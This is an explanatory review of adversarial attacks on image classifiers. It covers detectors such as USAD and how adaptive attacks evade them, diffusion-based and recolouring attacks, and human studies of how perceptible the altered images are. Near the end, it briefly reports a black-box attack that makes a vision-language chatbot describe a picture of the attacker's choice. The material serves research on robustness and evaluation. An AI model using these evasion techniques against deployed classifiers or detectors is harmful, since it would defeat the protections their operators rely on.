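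In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaluated ten early detection methods, including an MMD test, and found that attackers could evade all of them. Detectors that rely on generative models have had similar weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues note that one based on diffusion models is vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade a specific detector.

They also identify a weakness of MMD in this role. With common kernels it responds mainly to a shift in the average and much less to a change in spread, whereas attacks often leave their clearest traces in the spread. Their detector, USAD, therefore combines two other statistics, both computed on the features in the classifier's penultimate layer:

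- **Variance discrepancy (VD)** compares how widely the two sets spread. With the kernel from the MMD example, the spread of a set is 1 minus its average internal similarity. The two bell curves have spreads of about 0.42 and 0.57, and VD is the squared difference, about 0.02.
- **Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD)** compares stability. It adds random noise to each image many times, records how the features vary in response and uses MMD to compare these patterns of variation between the sets. Adversarial images tend to be close to a decision boundary, so their features should be less stable.

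USAD weights the two according to how much they vary and overlap on clean data. The table shows how often each test detected a batch containing only PGD images, at a budget of 4/255 on a CIFAR-10 network. SAMMD is a recent MMD-based detector, and the adaptive attack is also designed to keep the tested statistic small.

| Test | PGD, 10 images | PGD, 50 images | Adaptive, 10 images | Adaptive, 50 images |
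|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 83% | not in this comparison | not in this comparison |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| PCD | 49% | 100% | 39% | 91% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The adaptive attack nearly disables VD on small batches, so VD's perfect scores against ordinary PGD are weak evidence that it would detect a determined attacker. Evading both statistics at once is harder, and USAD's detection rate recovers as the batch grows.

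Mixing clean images into a batch makes an attack harder to detect. With batches of 50, USAD raised an alarm 90% of the time when two fifths of the images were adversarial and 35% of the time when one fifth were. VD alone raised an alarm on 78% of the most diluted batches, so combining the statistics can reduce detection when the attacker is not adapting. On entirely clean batches, USAD's false-alarm rate was 3.8%.

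Changes within a budget of 4/255 are hard to see, but the test detected them from ten images. The difference in features also proves that the image distributions differ, since identical image distributions would produce identical feature distributions. But the features come from the network under attack, which the perturbations were designed to disturb, so the test may exaggerate how far the images are from natural ones more generally.

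Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes in the incoming pictures can also trigger an alarm, so an alarm does not prove an attack. A batch of real photographs from ImageNet-A would probably trigger one too.

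## Attack methods that build realism into the search

An attacker can measure an image's closeness to natural images during the search as well as afterwards. The attacker then chooses how much weight the search gives to closeness relative to misclassification.

### The exchange rate between success and closeness

PGD treats every change within its budget as free and forbids every change beyond it. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, replace this hard limit with a probability density over altered images. Their method, AdvPP, draws its adversarial examples from

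p_adv(x | x₀, y) ∝ p_vic(x | y) · p_dis(x | x₀)

where x₀ is the original image and y is the wrong label the attacker wants. The factor p_vic is high where the attacked classifier leans towards y, and p_dis is high near the original. Because the two factors multiply, a very low value of either one makes an image improbable.

The misclassification factor is exp(−c·f(x, y)), where f is a loss that falls as the classifier leans towards y. In the simplest version, the closeness factor is exp(−D(x₀, x)), where D is a distance. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

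log p_adv = −c·f(x, y) − D(x₀, x) + constant

Lowering the loss by one unit is worth c units of extra distance, so c is an exchange rate.

Suppose an image can move in only one direction, by an amount x. The move adds c·x to the attacker's score for misclassification and subtracts x²/2 for lost closeness. The total, c·x − x²/2, has a slope of c − x, so it peaks at x = c. If the label changes at x = 2, the attacker needs c = 2 to put the peak on the boundary, and the loss of closeness is 2. With c = 3, the peak is at x = 3 and the loss is 4.5. The last unit of movement loses more closeness than the first two units combined, although the classifier already gives the wrong label at the boundary. The extra margin is useful only if something later weakens the attack, such as image compression.

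AdvPP draws samples from the density instead of looking for its peak. In the toy case, the samples follow a bell curve centred on c with a standard deviation of 1:

| c | Samples beyond the boundary at 2 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 84% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 98% | 8.5 |

Raising c from 1 to 2 increases attack success by 34 points and worsens realism by 1.5 units, while raising it from 3 to 4 increases success by 14 points and worsens realism by 3.5 units.

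How far the search goes also depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling after the label has changed, so the search continues. A loss proposed by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner drops to zero as soon as the wrong label scores highest. With this kind of loss, the peak in the toy case stays at x = 2 and the cost stays at 2, however large c becomes. AdvPP uses the Carlini–Wagner loss for handwritten digits and cross-entropy for photographs.

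If D is the squared L2 distance, p_dis is a bell curve around the original, and a slight rotation may cost far more than faint speckle. Zhang and colleagues therefore learn p_dis from images. For each MNIST digit, they train a small generative model on shifted, rotated and warped copies of that one digit, which builds in their own view of which changes keep its meaning. For each ImageNet photograph, they fine-tune a diffusion model on that one picture. At every denoising step, they then shift the model's next estimate by

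(c/T) · Σ · g

where T is the number of steps, g is the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and Σ is the variance the model allows at that step. The attack therefore pushes harder at steps where the diffusion model leaves more open.

They tested three values of c on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, attacking a ResNet-50. Higher values made the attack slightly more successful and the altered pictures slightly less realistic. As c rose from 5 to 10 to 20, success increased from 84.5% to 88.4% to 91.3%, while the share of comparisons in which people mistook the original for the altered picture fell from 31.2% to 28.3% to 25.4%.

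The result for digits is harder to interpret. AdvPP fooled an adversarially trained network 100% of the time, compared with 25% to 30% for three other attacks, but it discarded every sample that failed to fool the network, which guarantees a perfect score. At the settings compared, people still read about nine in ten of each attack's images as the original digit.

### Colour in place of pixel norms

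The distance D can also be a measure of perceived colour. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, PerC-AL, that minimises perceptual colour distance and needs manual tuning. PerC-AL uses the CIEDE2000 colour difference, ΔE, which divides a change in chroma by a term that grows with the chroma already present. This term is 1 for grey and 3.7 for a colour with a chroma of 60. The same small shift in chroma therefore produces a ΔE 3.7 times smaller on the vivid colour than on grey, so minimising ΔE favours changes to vivid colours. But ΔE still does not penalise speckle more than a smooth tint.

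Recolouring attacks avoid speckle by allowing only certain kinds of change:

- **SAE**, the "semantic adversarial examples" of Hossein Hosseini and Radha Poovendran, shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture and leaves its brightness values alone.
- **cAdv** recolours the picture with a network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs.
- **Natural Color Fool**, or NCF, divides the picture into regions and gives each one a colour scheme from a library of natural colour distributions.

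All three can change pixel values a great deal while leaving shapes in place. The restriction works only to the extent that colour doesn't decide the label. In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Chen and colleagues found that colour does decide the label for bird species. They computed NCF examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on two other networks. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 18% on photographs of bird species, compared with a fall from about 75% to 42% on photographs of car models.

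The paper's explanation is that colour distinguishes many of the species, such as the black-throated sparrow. When the attack recolours the throat, the bird in the picture may no longer belong to its original species, and a network may be right to change its answer. The success rate on birds is therefore too high by an unknown amount.

### Three ways to use a diffusion model

Diffusion models can restrain a much wider range of changes than colour rules can, because they have learned what pictures usually look like from huge numbers of photographs. Diff-PGD, DiffAttack and ACA use these models at different points in the search.

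Diff-PGD is the closest to ordinary PGD. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, keep the pixel budget but change which picture the classifier sees during the search. In every round, they add some noise to the current image, let a diffusion model remove it, and compute the loss on the cleaned version:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(clean(xₜ), y)) )

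Cleaning removes much of the faint speckle, so speckle does little to raise the loss, and the search favours changes that survive cleaning. Adding more noise lets the diffusion model redraw more of the picture, which preserves less of the original.

Diff-PGD produces an image that stays within the pixel budget and a cleaned version that looks less noisy and more realistic. The cleaned version may exceed the budget because it is not clipped after the last cleaning. A faster variant fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images at a budget of 16/255 and on 98.8% at 8/255.

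Xue and colleagues assess realism with example pictures and a survey of 87 people, comparing Diff-PGD with PGD at the same budget of 16/255. They also tested both attacks against a defender who runs a similar cleaning step before classifying. PGD images then fooled the ResNet-50 35% of the time, compared with 88% for the noisier Diff-PGD output and 72% for the cleaned one. Diff-PGD's higher rates would be expected, since its search rewards only what survives cleaning, and they are little evidence of how natural the images look.

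DiffAttack, by Chen and colleagues, changes a photograph's latent, the compressed version used inside Stable Diffusion. It first runs the denoising process backwards for a few steps to produce a partly noisy latent from which the model can rebuild the photograph. The attack then alters this latent, and the model denoises the result. In one example, the largest change to a colour value was 84% of the full range, compared with 6.3% for attacks limited to changes of 16/255.

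DiffAttack keeps the picture close to the original in two ways. It limits the number of backward steps. Diffusion models set the layout early in denoising and the details later, so going back only a few steps leaves the layout mostly fixed. It also penalises differences between the self-attention maps of the altered and unaltered latents. These maps record how strongly each part of the picture relates to every other part. The table shows the effects of both controls and of a step that improves the initial reconstruction. Untouched photographs had an FID of 57.8 in the same test.

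| Backward steps | Self-attention control | Improved reconstruction | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | no | 97.9 | 0.372 |
| 5 | no | no | 66.7 | 0.142 |
| 5 | yes | no | 63.5 | 0.131 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 62.3 | 0.126 |

These figures do not control for attack success. As Chen and colleagues point out, going back fewer steps also leaves the attack less room to change the image, so some of the improvement may come from a weaker attack. In another of their experiments, with examples computed on a VGG-19 network, removing the structure controls strengthened the attack but made the images less realistic as measured by FID. The average accuracy of ten other networks fell from 38.2% to 25.5%, while FID rose from 63.9 to 96.2.

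The white-box results are less favourable to DiffAttack. When it attacked Inception-v3, the network still labelled 13.9% of the images correctly, compared with only 0.1% under TI-FGSM, a restricted attack with a budget of 16/255. The two attacks had almost the same FID (62.3 for DiffAttack and 62.8 for TI-FGSM) and LPIPS (0.126 and 0.129). By these two measures, using a diffusion model brought almost no benefit against the network under attack. DiffAttack did better against other networks, lowering their average accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 80.5% for TI-FGSM.

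ACA intervenes earlier in the generation process. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it inverts the photograph into noise, alters that noise, and has the model regenerate the picture from it. Every step of the generation can then contribute to the attack, including those that determine the layout, so the result can look like a good photograph while differing clearly from the original.

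### Why a diffusion model gives no guarantee

A diffusion model gives unnatural images a low probability, but not zero. In AdvPP's density, a large enough c can outweigh the closeness factor wherever that factor is above zero. Replacing a bell curve with a diffusion model changes which images get a low probability, but the attacker still sets the trade-off between closeness and attack success.

The model may also be an unreliable guide to realism on the inputs an attack produces, because a denoiser learns from photographs with random noise added, and a latent that an attacker has optimised is not random noise. Jiang and colleagues show that the fully inverted latent of a photograph reproduces it almost exactly, but that a minor change to the latent, especially an adversarial one, can produce a picture that no longer matches the photograph. A change can also be too faint for the model to remove,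 as in the earlier method that Collins and colleagues examined.

Even a perfect model of natural images would not stop an attack from changing an image's true class, because a photograph of another class is just as natural. Some classifiers make such a change more likely. When Zhang and colleagues sampled from the misclassification factor alone, they got vague shapes with an ordinary MNIST network but clearly recognisable digits of the target class with an adversarially trained one. An attack has to make larger changes to the features people see when the classifier relies more on those features, so attacks on the adversarially trained network tend to draw the target digit into the image.

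In *VENOM*, Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) compared attacks that generate images from noise and judged that two of them, SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser, produced invalid images in nearly half of cases. Every classifier usually mislabels a ruined image, so the image counts as a success against all of them. The researchers therefore consider the two attacks' high success rates on unseen networks misleading, and say that a fair comparison would need people to filter out the ruined images by hand.

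### Comparing attacks at equal success

Counting ruined images as successes inflates an attack's success rate, and comparing average image quality can mislead when attacks have different success rates. Suppose 80 of 100 photographs are one unit from the boundary and 20 are three units away. By the toy formula, fooling the classifier causes a quality loss of 0.5 on each of the 80 easy photographs and 4.5 on each of the 20 hard ones. An attack that fools the classifier only on the easy photographs has a success rate of 80% and an average quality loss of 0.5 on its successes. If a second attack produces the same 80 images and also succeeds on the 20 hard photographs, its success rate is 100% and its average loss is 1.3. The second attack appears less realistic, although it does equally well on the 80 photographs where both succeed.

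The cleanest remedy is to compare quality only on images on which both attacks succeed. Most published results are averages over the whole test set, so the next best option is to compare attacks with similar overall success rates. No matching is needed when one attack is better on both success and quality, provided the quality measure is sound.

VENOM's ablation compares variants of the attack at nearly the same success rate. The attack adds a push towards a wrong label at each denoising step. A switch turns the push off once the classifier gives the wrong label, and back on if later denoising restores the right one. Momentum averages the push's direction over several steps. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues generated 2,330 images from text prompts to attack a ResNet-50, and computed FID against clean images from the same generator. The last column shows success after DiffPure, a diffusion-based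 defence, has cleaned the image.

| Version | White-box success | FID | Success after DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither device | 98.8% | 36.1 | 50.7% |
| Momentum only | 99.8% | 32.5 | 49.3% |
| Switch only | 98.9% | 15.1 | 43.7% |
| Both | 99.2% | 14.5 | 45.6% |

The switch cuts FID by more than half, with almost the same white-box success. As in the toy case where the push ends at the boundary, the attack no longer makes changes that don't help against the network it was made for. But without that extra movement past the boundary, success after DiffPure falls by about five points.

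The comparison with AdvDiff, an earlier diffusion attack, is also fair because the two success rates are similar. AdvDiff reached 98.8% with an FID of 34.3, and VENOM reached 99.2% with an FID of 14.5. The other two rivals, SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser, had much lower success rates (55.2% and 31.4%), so their FIDs of 27.8 and 21.3 are not directly comparable. The ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of the clean generated images even without an attack. If any wrong label counts as a success, AdvDiffuser's rate is only about 3 percentage points above that baseline.

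VENOM can also start from an existing photograph, but its results in that setting are less clear. AdvDiff had the best FID (34.5, against 36.4 for VENOM) but an LPIPS of 0.71, about five times VENOM's 0.14. An LPIPS that high is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that all the methods produce pictures that look almost identical to the originals.

### Separating the two goals

Jiang and colleagues treat the attack as a problem of preference alignment, which normally means adjusting a generative model towards what people like. Here, the attacker wants the picture to match the original and to mislead classifiers. Optimising both at once leads to what they call reward hacking, where the search makes the attack more successful by damaging the picture. When they tested a version with a single combined objective, increasing the weight on similarity raised SSIM but lowered attack success.

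The APA method handles closeness to the original photograph and attack success in separate stages. The first stage fine-tunes a small set of added weights in the diffusion model on the photograph, until the model can rebuild it even from a perturbed latent. The second searches for a latent that misleads a surrogate classifier. It relies on the fine-tuned model and a limit on how far the latent may move, rather than a similarity term, to keep the image close to the photograph. A variant changes the numerical representation of the text prompt instead of the latent.

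The table shows their comparison, which used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and averaged success over nine other networks. The aesthetic score comes from a network that predicts how attractive people would find a picture. The network does not compare the picture with the original.

| Attack | Success | LPIPS | SSIM | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photographs) | 6.8% | 0 | 1 | 4.99 |
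| SAE | 36.4% | 0.43 | 0.79 | 5.00 |
| cAdv | 32.0% | 0.15 | 0.98 | 4.85 |
| NCF | 41.9% | 0.40 | 0.83 | 4.97 |
| Diff-PGD with momentum | 57.5% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 4.69 |
| ACA | 59.5% | 0.37 | 0.61 | 5.38 |
| APA, latent | 88.0% | 0.23 | 0.69 | 5.39 |
| APA, prompt | 62.1% | 0.09 | 0.82 | 5.22 |

ACA and the prompt version of APA are the fairest to compare because they have similar success rates. The prompt version's LPIPS is a quarter of ACA's, and its SSIM is 0.82, compared with 0.61 for ACA. The latent version of APA also beats ACA on success, LPIPS and SSIM, so separating the goals seems to improve the trade-off rather than just exchange realism for success. APA's two versions still differ in that way, since the latent version's success rate is 26 points higher than the prompt version's, but its LPIPS is 0.23 instead of 0.09.

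The latent version has a better LPIPS than the recolouring attack NCF but a worse SSIM. Rebuilding a photograph with the fine-tuned diffusion model lowers SSIM to 0.85 even without an attack, which explains part of the loss. Recolouring attacks avoid this loss because they don't use a diffusion model.

The aesthetic scores show that an image can look realistic even when it differs greatly from the original. ACA's images score higher than the original photographs, although they are among the furthest from them by SSIM and LPIPS. Diffusion models tend to polish images when redrawing them, and under the SCOOTER definition this polish could even count against an attack.

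### Paying for a margin

DASH uses no diffusion model. Nafi and colleagues run ten existing norm-based attacks, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), and blend their outputs with learned weights. The blend becomes the starting point for another round, usually for three rounds in all. The weights minimise

1.3 · p + (1 − SSIM)

where p is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The exchange rate here is 1.3: lowering that confidence by 0.1 is worth giving up 0.13 of SSIM.

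Their main result is a success rate 20.63 percentage points higher than that of AdvAD, a recent diffusion-based attack. This figure is an average over five conditions on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, one with no further defence and four with different kinds of filtering that try to remove the perturbation. The table also includes two other attacks from the same test.

| Attack | Success without filtering | Average over five conditions | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
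|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAD | 82.2% | 79.1% | 0.832 | 0.0288 | 45.7 |
| DiffAttack | 77.5% | 77.2% | 0.912 | 0.0169 | 42.3 |
| CW | 100% | 84.1% | 0.944 | 0.0153 | 32.5 |
| DASH | 100% | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.0139 | 41.1 |

DASH beats AdvAD on every measure in the table, including attack success, so their realism can be compared without matching their success rates. DASH improves FID by 4.6 on this network. The larger figure of 5.7 in the paper's summary matches the result for a second CIFAR-100 network.

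CW is the more informative comparison for DASH, because both attacks succeed every time without filtering. Their SSIM is then nearly the same, DASH has a slightly better LPIPS, and CW has a clearly better FID. DASH has a higher success rate only when the images are filtered. Nafi and colleagues explain that CW's loss stops strengthening the attack once the label is wrong, while theirs keeps lowering the confidence in the correct label. DASH therefore gains a margin, as in the toy case with c = 3, and this margin protects the attack from filtering.

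CW also compared well with the diffusion attacks. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network without filtering, it succeeded 98.5% of the time with an FID of 6.8. DiffAttack reached 92.5% with an FID of 40.8, AdvAD 89.2% with 50.1, and Diff-PGD 76.2% with 45.6. CW also had the best SSIM and LPIPS of the four. CW dates from 2017 and needed careful tuning to get these results. With filtering included, its average success rate fell to 85.0%, below DiffAttack and AdvAD. So an attacker with full access and no filter to get past doesn't seem to need a diffusion model to stay close to the original, at least by these measures.

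The number of rounds gives another view of the exchange on the first CIFAR-100 network:

| Rounds | Average success | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9% | 0.985 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 99.5% | 0.946 | 43.3 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.944 | 41.1 |
| 5 | 99.98% | 0.929 | 48.3 |

Nafi and colleagues suggest that the second round helps the search escape from poor solutions. It may also help by allowing larger changes to the image. Most of the blended attacks have an L-infinity budget of 7/255, and each round starts from the previous round's output. If each round also measures its budget from that output, two rounds can change a colour value by up to 14/255.

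### Searching with the target's own answers

AdvPP needs the gradient of the attacked classifier, and so do the other attacks above unless they use a surrogate. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same density but estimates the gradient by querying the target for its class probabilities. At each denoising step, the attack tries small changes to the latent and measures how the probability of a wrong label responds. It then moves the latent in the direction that seems to raise that probability. As soon as the classifier gives a wrong label, the attempts at that step end and denoising continues, which is similar to how VENOM's switch works.

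Averaged over eleven attacked networks, the method reduced accuracy to 12.1% with an FID of 59.6, using 720 queries per image. The strongest surrogate-based attack, the latent version of APA, left accuracy at 17.7% with an FID of 72.0. The new attack is better on both measures, but it adapts each image using the target network's output probabilities, which APA does not use. The result is therefore good evidence that access to those probabilities can replace some of the visible change that surrogate attacks need, but weaker evidence that the search itself is better.

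Two additions also use the prompt. One steers the denoising towards the label that the target currently ranks second. It lowered accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 points, depending on which of six estimation methods the attack used, but it can add features of the competing class to the image. The other searches for a slightly altered prompt that makes a wrong label more likely. With up to 60 queries per latent update, it lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7. Attack success therefore rose while realism stayed nearly fixed, although the extra queries used in the prompt search may account for part of the gain.

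## What human observers notice

Most papers that propose an attack judge its images with automated scores. Imperceptibility and realism depend on what people see, however, so the direct test is to ask them. Researchers have put three different questions to viewers:

- **Is this image altered?** The viewer sees one picture at a time. If the images are realistic, people suspect them no more often than untouched photographs.
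- **Which of these is altered?** The viewer sees the altered image next to its original or another real picture. If people can't tell them apart, they pick the altered one half the time.
- **What does this image show?** If the attack preserves the label, people name the same object as before.

An image can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, people usually gave Song and colleagues' generated digits the intended label, but they could also usually pick them out when shown next to real digits.

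### The SCOOTER experiments

SCOOTER is the most thorough study of whether people suspect a single image. Fazlija and colleagues collected complete sets of ratings from 346 people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. They ran a separate experiment for each of six attacks, with 50 to 74 participants each. Three of the attacks recolour a photograph (SAE, cAdv and Natural Color Fool) and three use a diffusion model (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA).

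Each participant went through four stages:

1. Read the digits in five colour-blindness test plates without a mistake.
2. Study examples of what counts as modified, including filters, strong noise, odd colours and unusually sharp edges.
3. Pick the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had edited these pictures by hand, so nobody learned the traces of a particular attack.
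4. Rate 106 pictures, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) through 0 (unsure) to +2 (definitely real).

Of the 106 pictures, 50 were untouched photographs, 50 came from the attack and six were attention checks. Three of the six were badly damaged photographs that participants had to rate as modified, and the other three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Fazlija and colleagues discarded the ratings of anyone who failed two or more checks. They invited 128 people to the SAE experiment and kept 74. Of the rest, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the picture pairs, five failed the attention checks, and 16 dropped out or had technical problems.

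The photographs were 2,966 ImageNet pictures, each showing one recognisable object. All six attacks had to fool the same network, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255, which the researchers chose so that an attack could not succeed with very faint speckle. They also favoured photographs that this network classified correctly with high confidence, and cropped or replaced pictures with watermarks, borders or filters. Both choices make the test harder for the attacks, because fooling a robust, confident network takes a larger change and people can more easily recognise a clean photograph as real.

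### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose that in a small study, untouched photographs get an average rating of 0.9 and altered images get 0.4. The gap is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.4. An ordinary significance test gives p = 0.21, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a fifth of the time. The study is too small to show whether people could tell the images apart, because the data are compatible with no gap and also with a gap of a full point. If a nonsignificant result is taken to mean that people can't tell the images apart, a bad attack passes more easily the smaller the study is.

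Fazlija and colleagues therefore use a procedure called two one-sided tests, which puts the burden of proof on the attacker. Let Δ be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of altered ones. With a margin of 0.2, the procedure is:

1. Assume that Δ is −0.2 or lower, so that altered images look clearly *more* real than photographs, and test whether the data contradict this.
2. Assume that Δ is 0.2 or higher, so that altered images look clearly less real, and test whether the data contradict this.
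3. Call the two kinds of image equivalent only if the data contradict both assumptions, with p below 0.05 each time.

The table applies this to the small study and to a larger invented one.

| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| Gap Δ | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary test for any difference | p = 0.21 | p = 0.001 |
| Test against Δ ≤ −0.2 | p = 0.04 | p < 0.001 |
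| Test against Δ ≥ 0.2 | p = 0.77 | p < 0.001 |
| Equivalent? | not established | yes |

The ordinary test would favour the attack in the small study, although its images look worse. In the large study, people rate the altered images slightly lower, but the data show that the gap is within the margin.

Some raters are stricter than others, some pictures look odder than others, and each SCOOTER participant saw a different random selection of pictures. Fazlija and colleagues therefore estimate Δ with a mixed-effects model, which treats raters and pictures as sources of variation.

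The margin of 0.2 is based on how much the rating of untouched photographs can vary with the choice of raters, not on a measurement of what viewers overlook. For each of the three recolouring experiments, Fazlija and colleagues simulated 50 million groups of 50 people, drawn from the actual participants, and computed how each group rated the untouched photographs. The widest range was from 0.75 to 1.11, or just under 0.2 on either side of the overall average. The simulation probably underestimates the variation, because groups of 50 drawn from 61 or 74 people share most of their members.

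### Ratings for six attacks

The table lists the attacks from the least to the most successful.

| Attack | Success rate | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| SAE | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
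| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

None of the six attacks passed, and the test against Δ ≥ 0.2 gave a p-value of 1.000 for each. Failing to reject that hypothesis does not prove it, but a p-value so close to 1 means that the reverse test would be highly significant. Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the margin. People did see the difference, and a somewhat looser margin would not have let any of the attacks pass.

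The attacks left different traces. Natural Color Fool often tinted the whole picture in a strong colour, cAdv added patches of colour, and SAE tended towards a subtler grey. DiffAttack smoothed textures unrealistically and damaged written text. AdvPP sharpened edges and warped the background. ACA produced essentially new pictures, with a somewhat abstract main object and little background detail.

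Fazlija and colleagues had expected newer and more complex attacks to look better. The diffusion attacks did mostly get better ratings than the recolouring ones, but SAE, the simplest of the six, had a better average than every other attack except AdvPP.

Ratings of the untouched photographs also varied between experiments, from 0.59 alongside AdvPP images to 1.03 alongside Natural Color Fool images. The difference of 0.44 is more than twice the margin, even though the photographs came from the same collection. People in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also took more than eight seconds per picture, compared with about six in the others. When the altered images are less obvious, people seem to examine every picture more closely and become less sure of real photographs too. An average rating therefore depends partly on what else the rater saw, so the gap is worth checking too.

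### Do more successful attacks look worse?

Fazlija and colleagues write that an attack's success against the model does not correlate with its imperceptibility. Their own figures suggest otherwise. Rank the attacks by success and again by visibility, with the best-rated attack counted as the least visible. AdvPP, SAE and Natural Color Fool have the same rank on both lists, while cAdv is off by two places and ACA and DiffAttack by one each. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, uses the squares of these differences:

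1 − 6 · (4 + 1 + 1) / (6 · 35) = 0.83

Measuring visibility by the gap to real images instead gives squared differences that add up to 10 and a correlation of 0.71, so the more successful attacks were generally the more visible ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Fazlija and colleagues word it differently, saying that a high success rate does not align with high imperceptibility, which fits a trade-off well.

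Six attacks are too few to settle whether success and visibility are related. If they were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would still turn up about 6% of the time for the ratings and 14% for the gaps. The result also depends on which attacks are in the sample. Without AdvPP and Natural Color Fool, the two extremes, the correlation falls to 0.4 for the ratings and to zero for the gaps. However, within each family of three attacks, the order of success exactly matches the order of visibility by either measure. Adding a seventh attack that the team tested, which had no access to the victim network, raises the correlations to 0.89 for the ratings and 0.82 for the gaps.

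Each attack also ran at only one strength, with settings from its developers. AdvPP used a weight of 5 on misclassification, apparently the lowest of the three its developers had tried, so a higher weight could probably have raised its success rate with some loss of realism. The figures therefore compare six methods, each at an arbitrary strength, and don't show how much more visible any one attack becomes as its success rate rises.

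The attacks were also rated on different photographs, because people only saw images that had fooled the network. AdvPP fooled it with 241 photographs, presumably among the easiest to attack, and Natural Color Fool with more than 2,700. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from the photographs rather than the attacks. Fazlija and colleagues have published the ratings of individual images, so it should be possible to compare attacks on the photographs where both succeeded.

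The figures are more useful for judging which attacks are inefficient. ACA and DiffAttack both beat cAdv on success and rating, so an attack can succeed as often as cAdv without looking as poor. Measured by the gap, ACA also beats SAE on both. No rival beats any of the other four attacks on both. No attack in the study combined a high success rate with a good rating, but these results come from a single robust network, and testing on a different one could change both the success rates and the ratings.

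### Smaller studies with other questions

Other teams have reported much more favourable results for their attacks, usually after asking an easier question.

Xue and colleagues surveyed 87 people, most of them unfamiliar with adversarial attacks, to compare how realistic Diff-PGD and PGD images look. Each of ten questions showed an original ImageNet photograph side by side with its PGD and Diff-PGD versions, in random order, with both attacks limited to changes of 16/255. Participants read a warning that some images contained malicious noise and selected every version that looked realistic. They chose Diff-PGD versions more often than PGD versions.

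The survey supports the claim that Diff-PGD looks better than PGD at the same budget, at least for ten photographs. It is a weak test of whether Diff-PGD images look real, because PGD at 16/255 leaves visible speckle and a less noisy version beside it will tend to look realistic by comparison. Showing that the images pass for photographs would have required an equivalence test against the originals.

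In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) studied an adversarial patch, which changes only one small region of a picture. Their attack places the patch where the network is sensitive and the texture hides changes, and it avoids altering the base colour of pixels. Patches that covered 14% of the picture made four ordinary ImageNet networks give a chosen wrong label more than 99% of the time.

The 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and 82% already knew about adversarial examples. Each person saw 20 pairs of a clean and an altered image, ten with images altered by IAP and ten with images altered by a baseline, PGD confined to a patch with a budget of 16/255. For each pair, they could answer that the left image was adversarial, the right one was, both looked clean, or both looked adversarial. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of IAP pairs (about 12 of 280 answers) and 94.5%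 of baseline pairs.

A detection rate of 4.2% is impressive for expert viewers who had the original next to the altered image. But it isn't comparable with a test in which people have to choose one of the two, where someone who sees no difference still gets half the answers right. Suppose that a share s of viewers notice the change and the rest guess when they must. The share of right answers in a forced choice is then

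s + (1 − s)/2

Detection rates from different tests can be compared by estimating s, the share of comparisons in which people can see the difference. If they are allowed to answer "both look clean", they are right only in that share. If they must choose one image, they also guess right in half of the remaining comparisons, so their accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2. A rate of 4.2% in the first kind of test is therefore equivalent to about 52% in a forced choice. In AdvPP's pair test, people picked the right image in 68.8% of comparisons at the gentlest setting, which gives s = 38%. People spotted Song and colleagues' digits 76.8% of the time, which gives s = 54%.

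This conversion is crude, because a viewer may have a faint suspicion that would sway a forced guess but still choose "both look clean" when that option is available. The baseline may have made this more likely, since half the pairs contained an obvious square of speckle and participants could reasonably conclude that adversarial images looked like that. A forced choice on IAP images alone would be a stricter test.

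A more recent attack, M-Attack-V2, targets chatbots that can read images. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), it made GPT-6.1 Sol describe a picture of the attacker's choice 61% of the time at a budget of 16/255, compared with 40% for its predecessor, M-Attack. The team reports that people found the two attacks visually comparable in a human study it describes as small. M-Attack-V2 did change pictures slightly more, with the average change per colour value rising from 0.030 to 0.038 of the full range, or from about eight levels to ten. As with Diff-PGD, looking no worse than another attack doesn't mean that the pictures look unaltered.

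### How the set-up changes the answer

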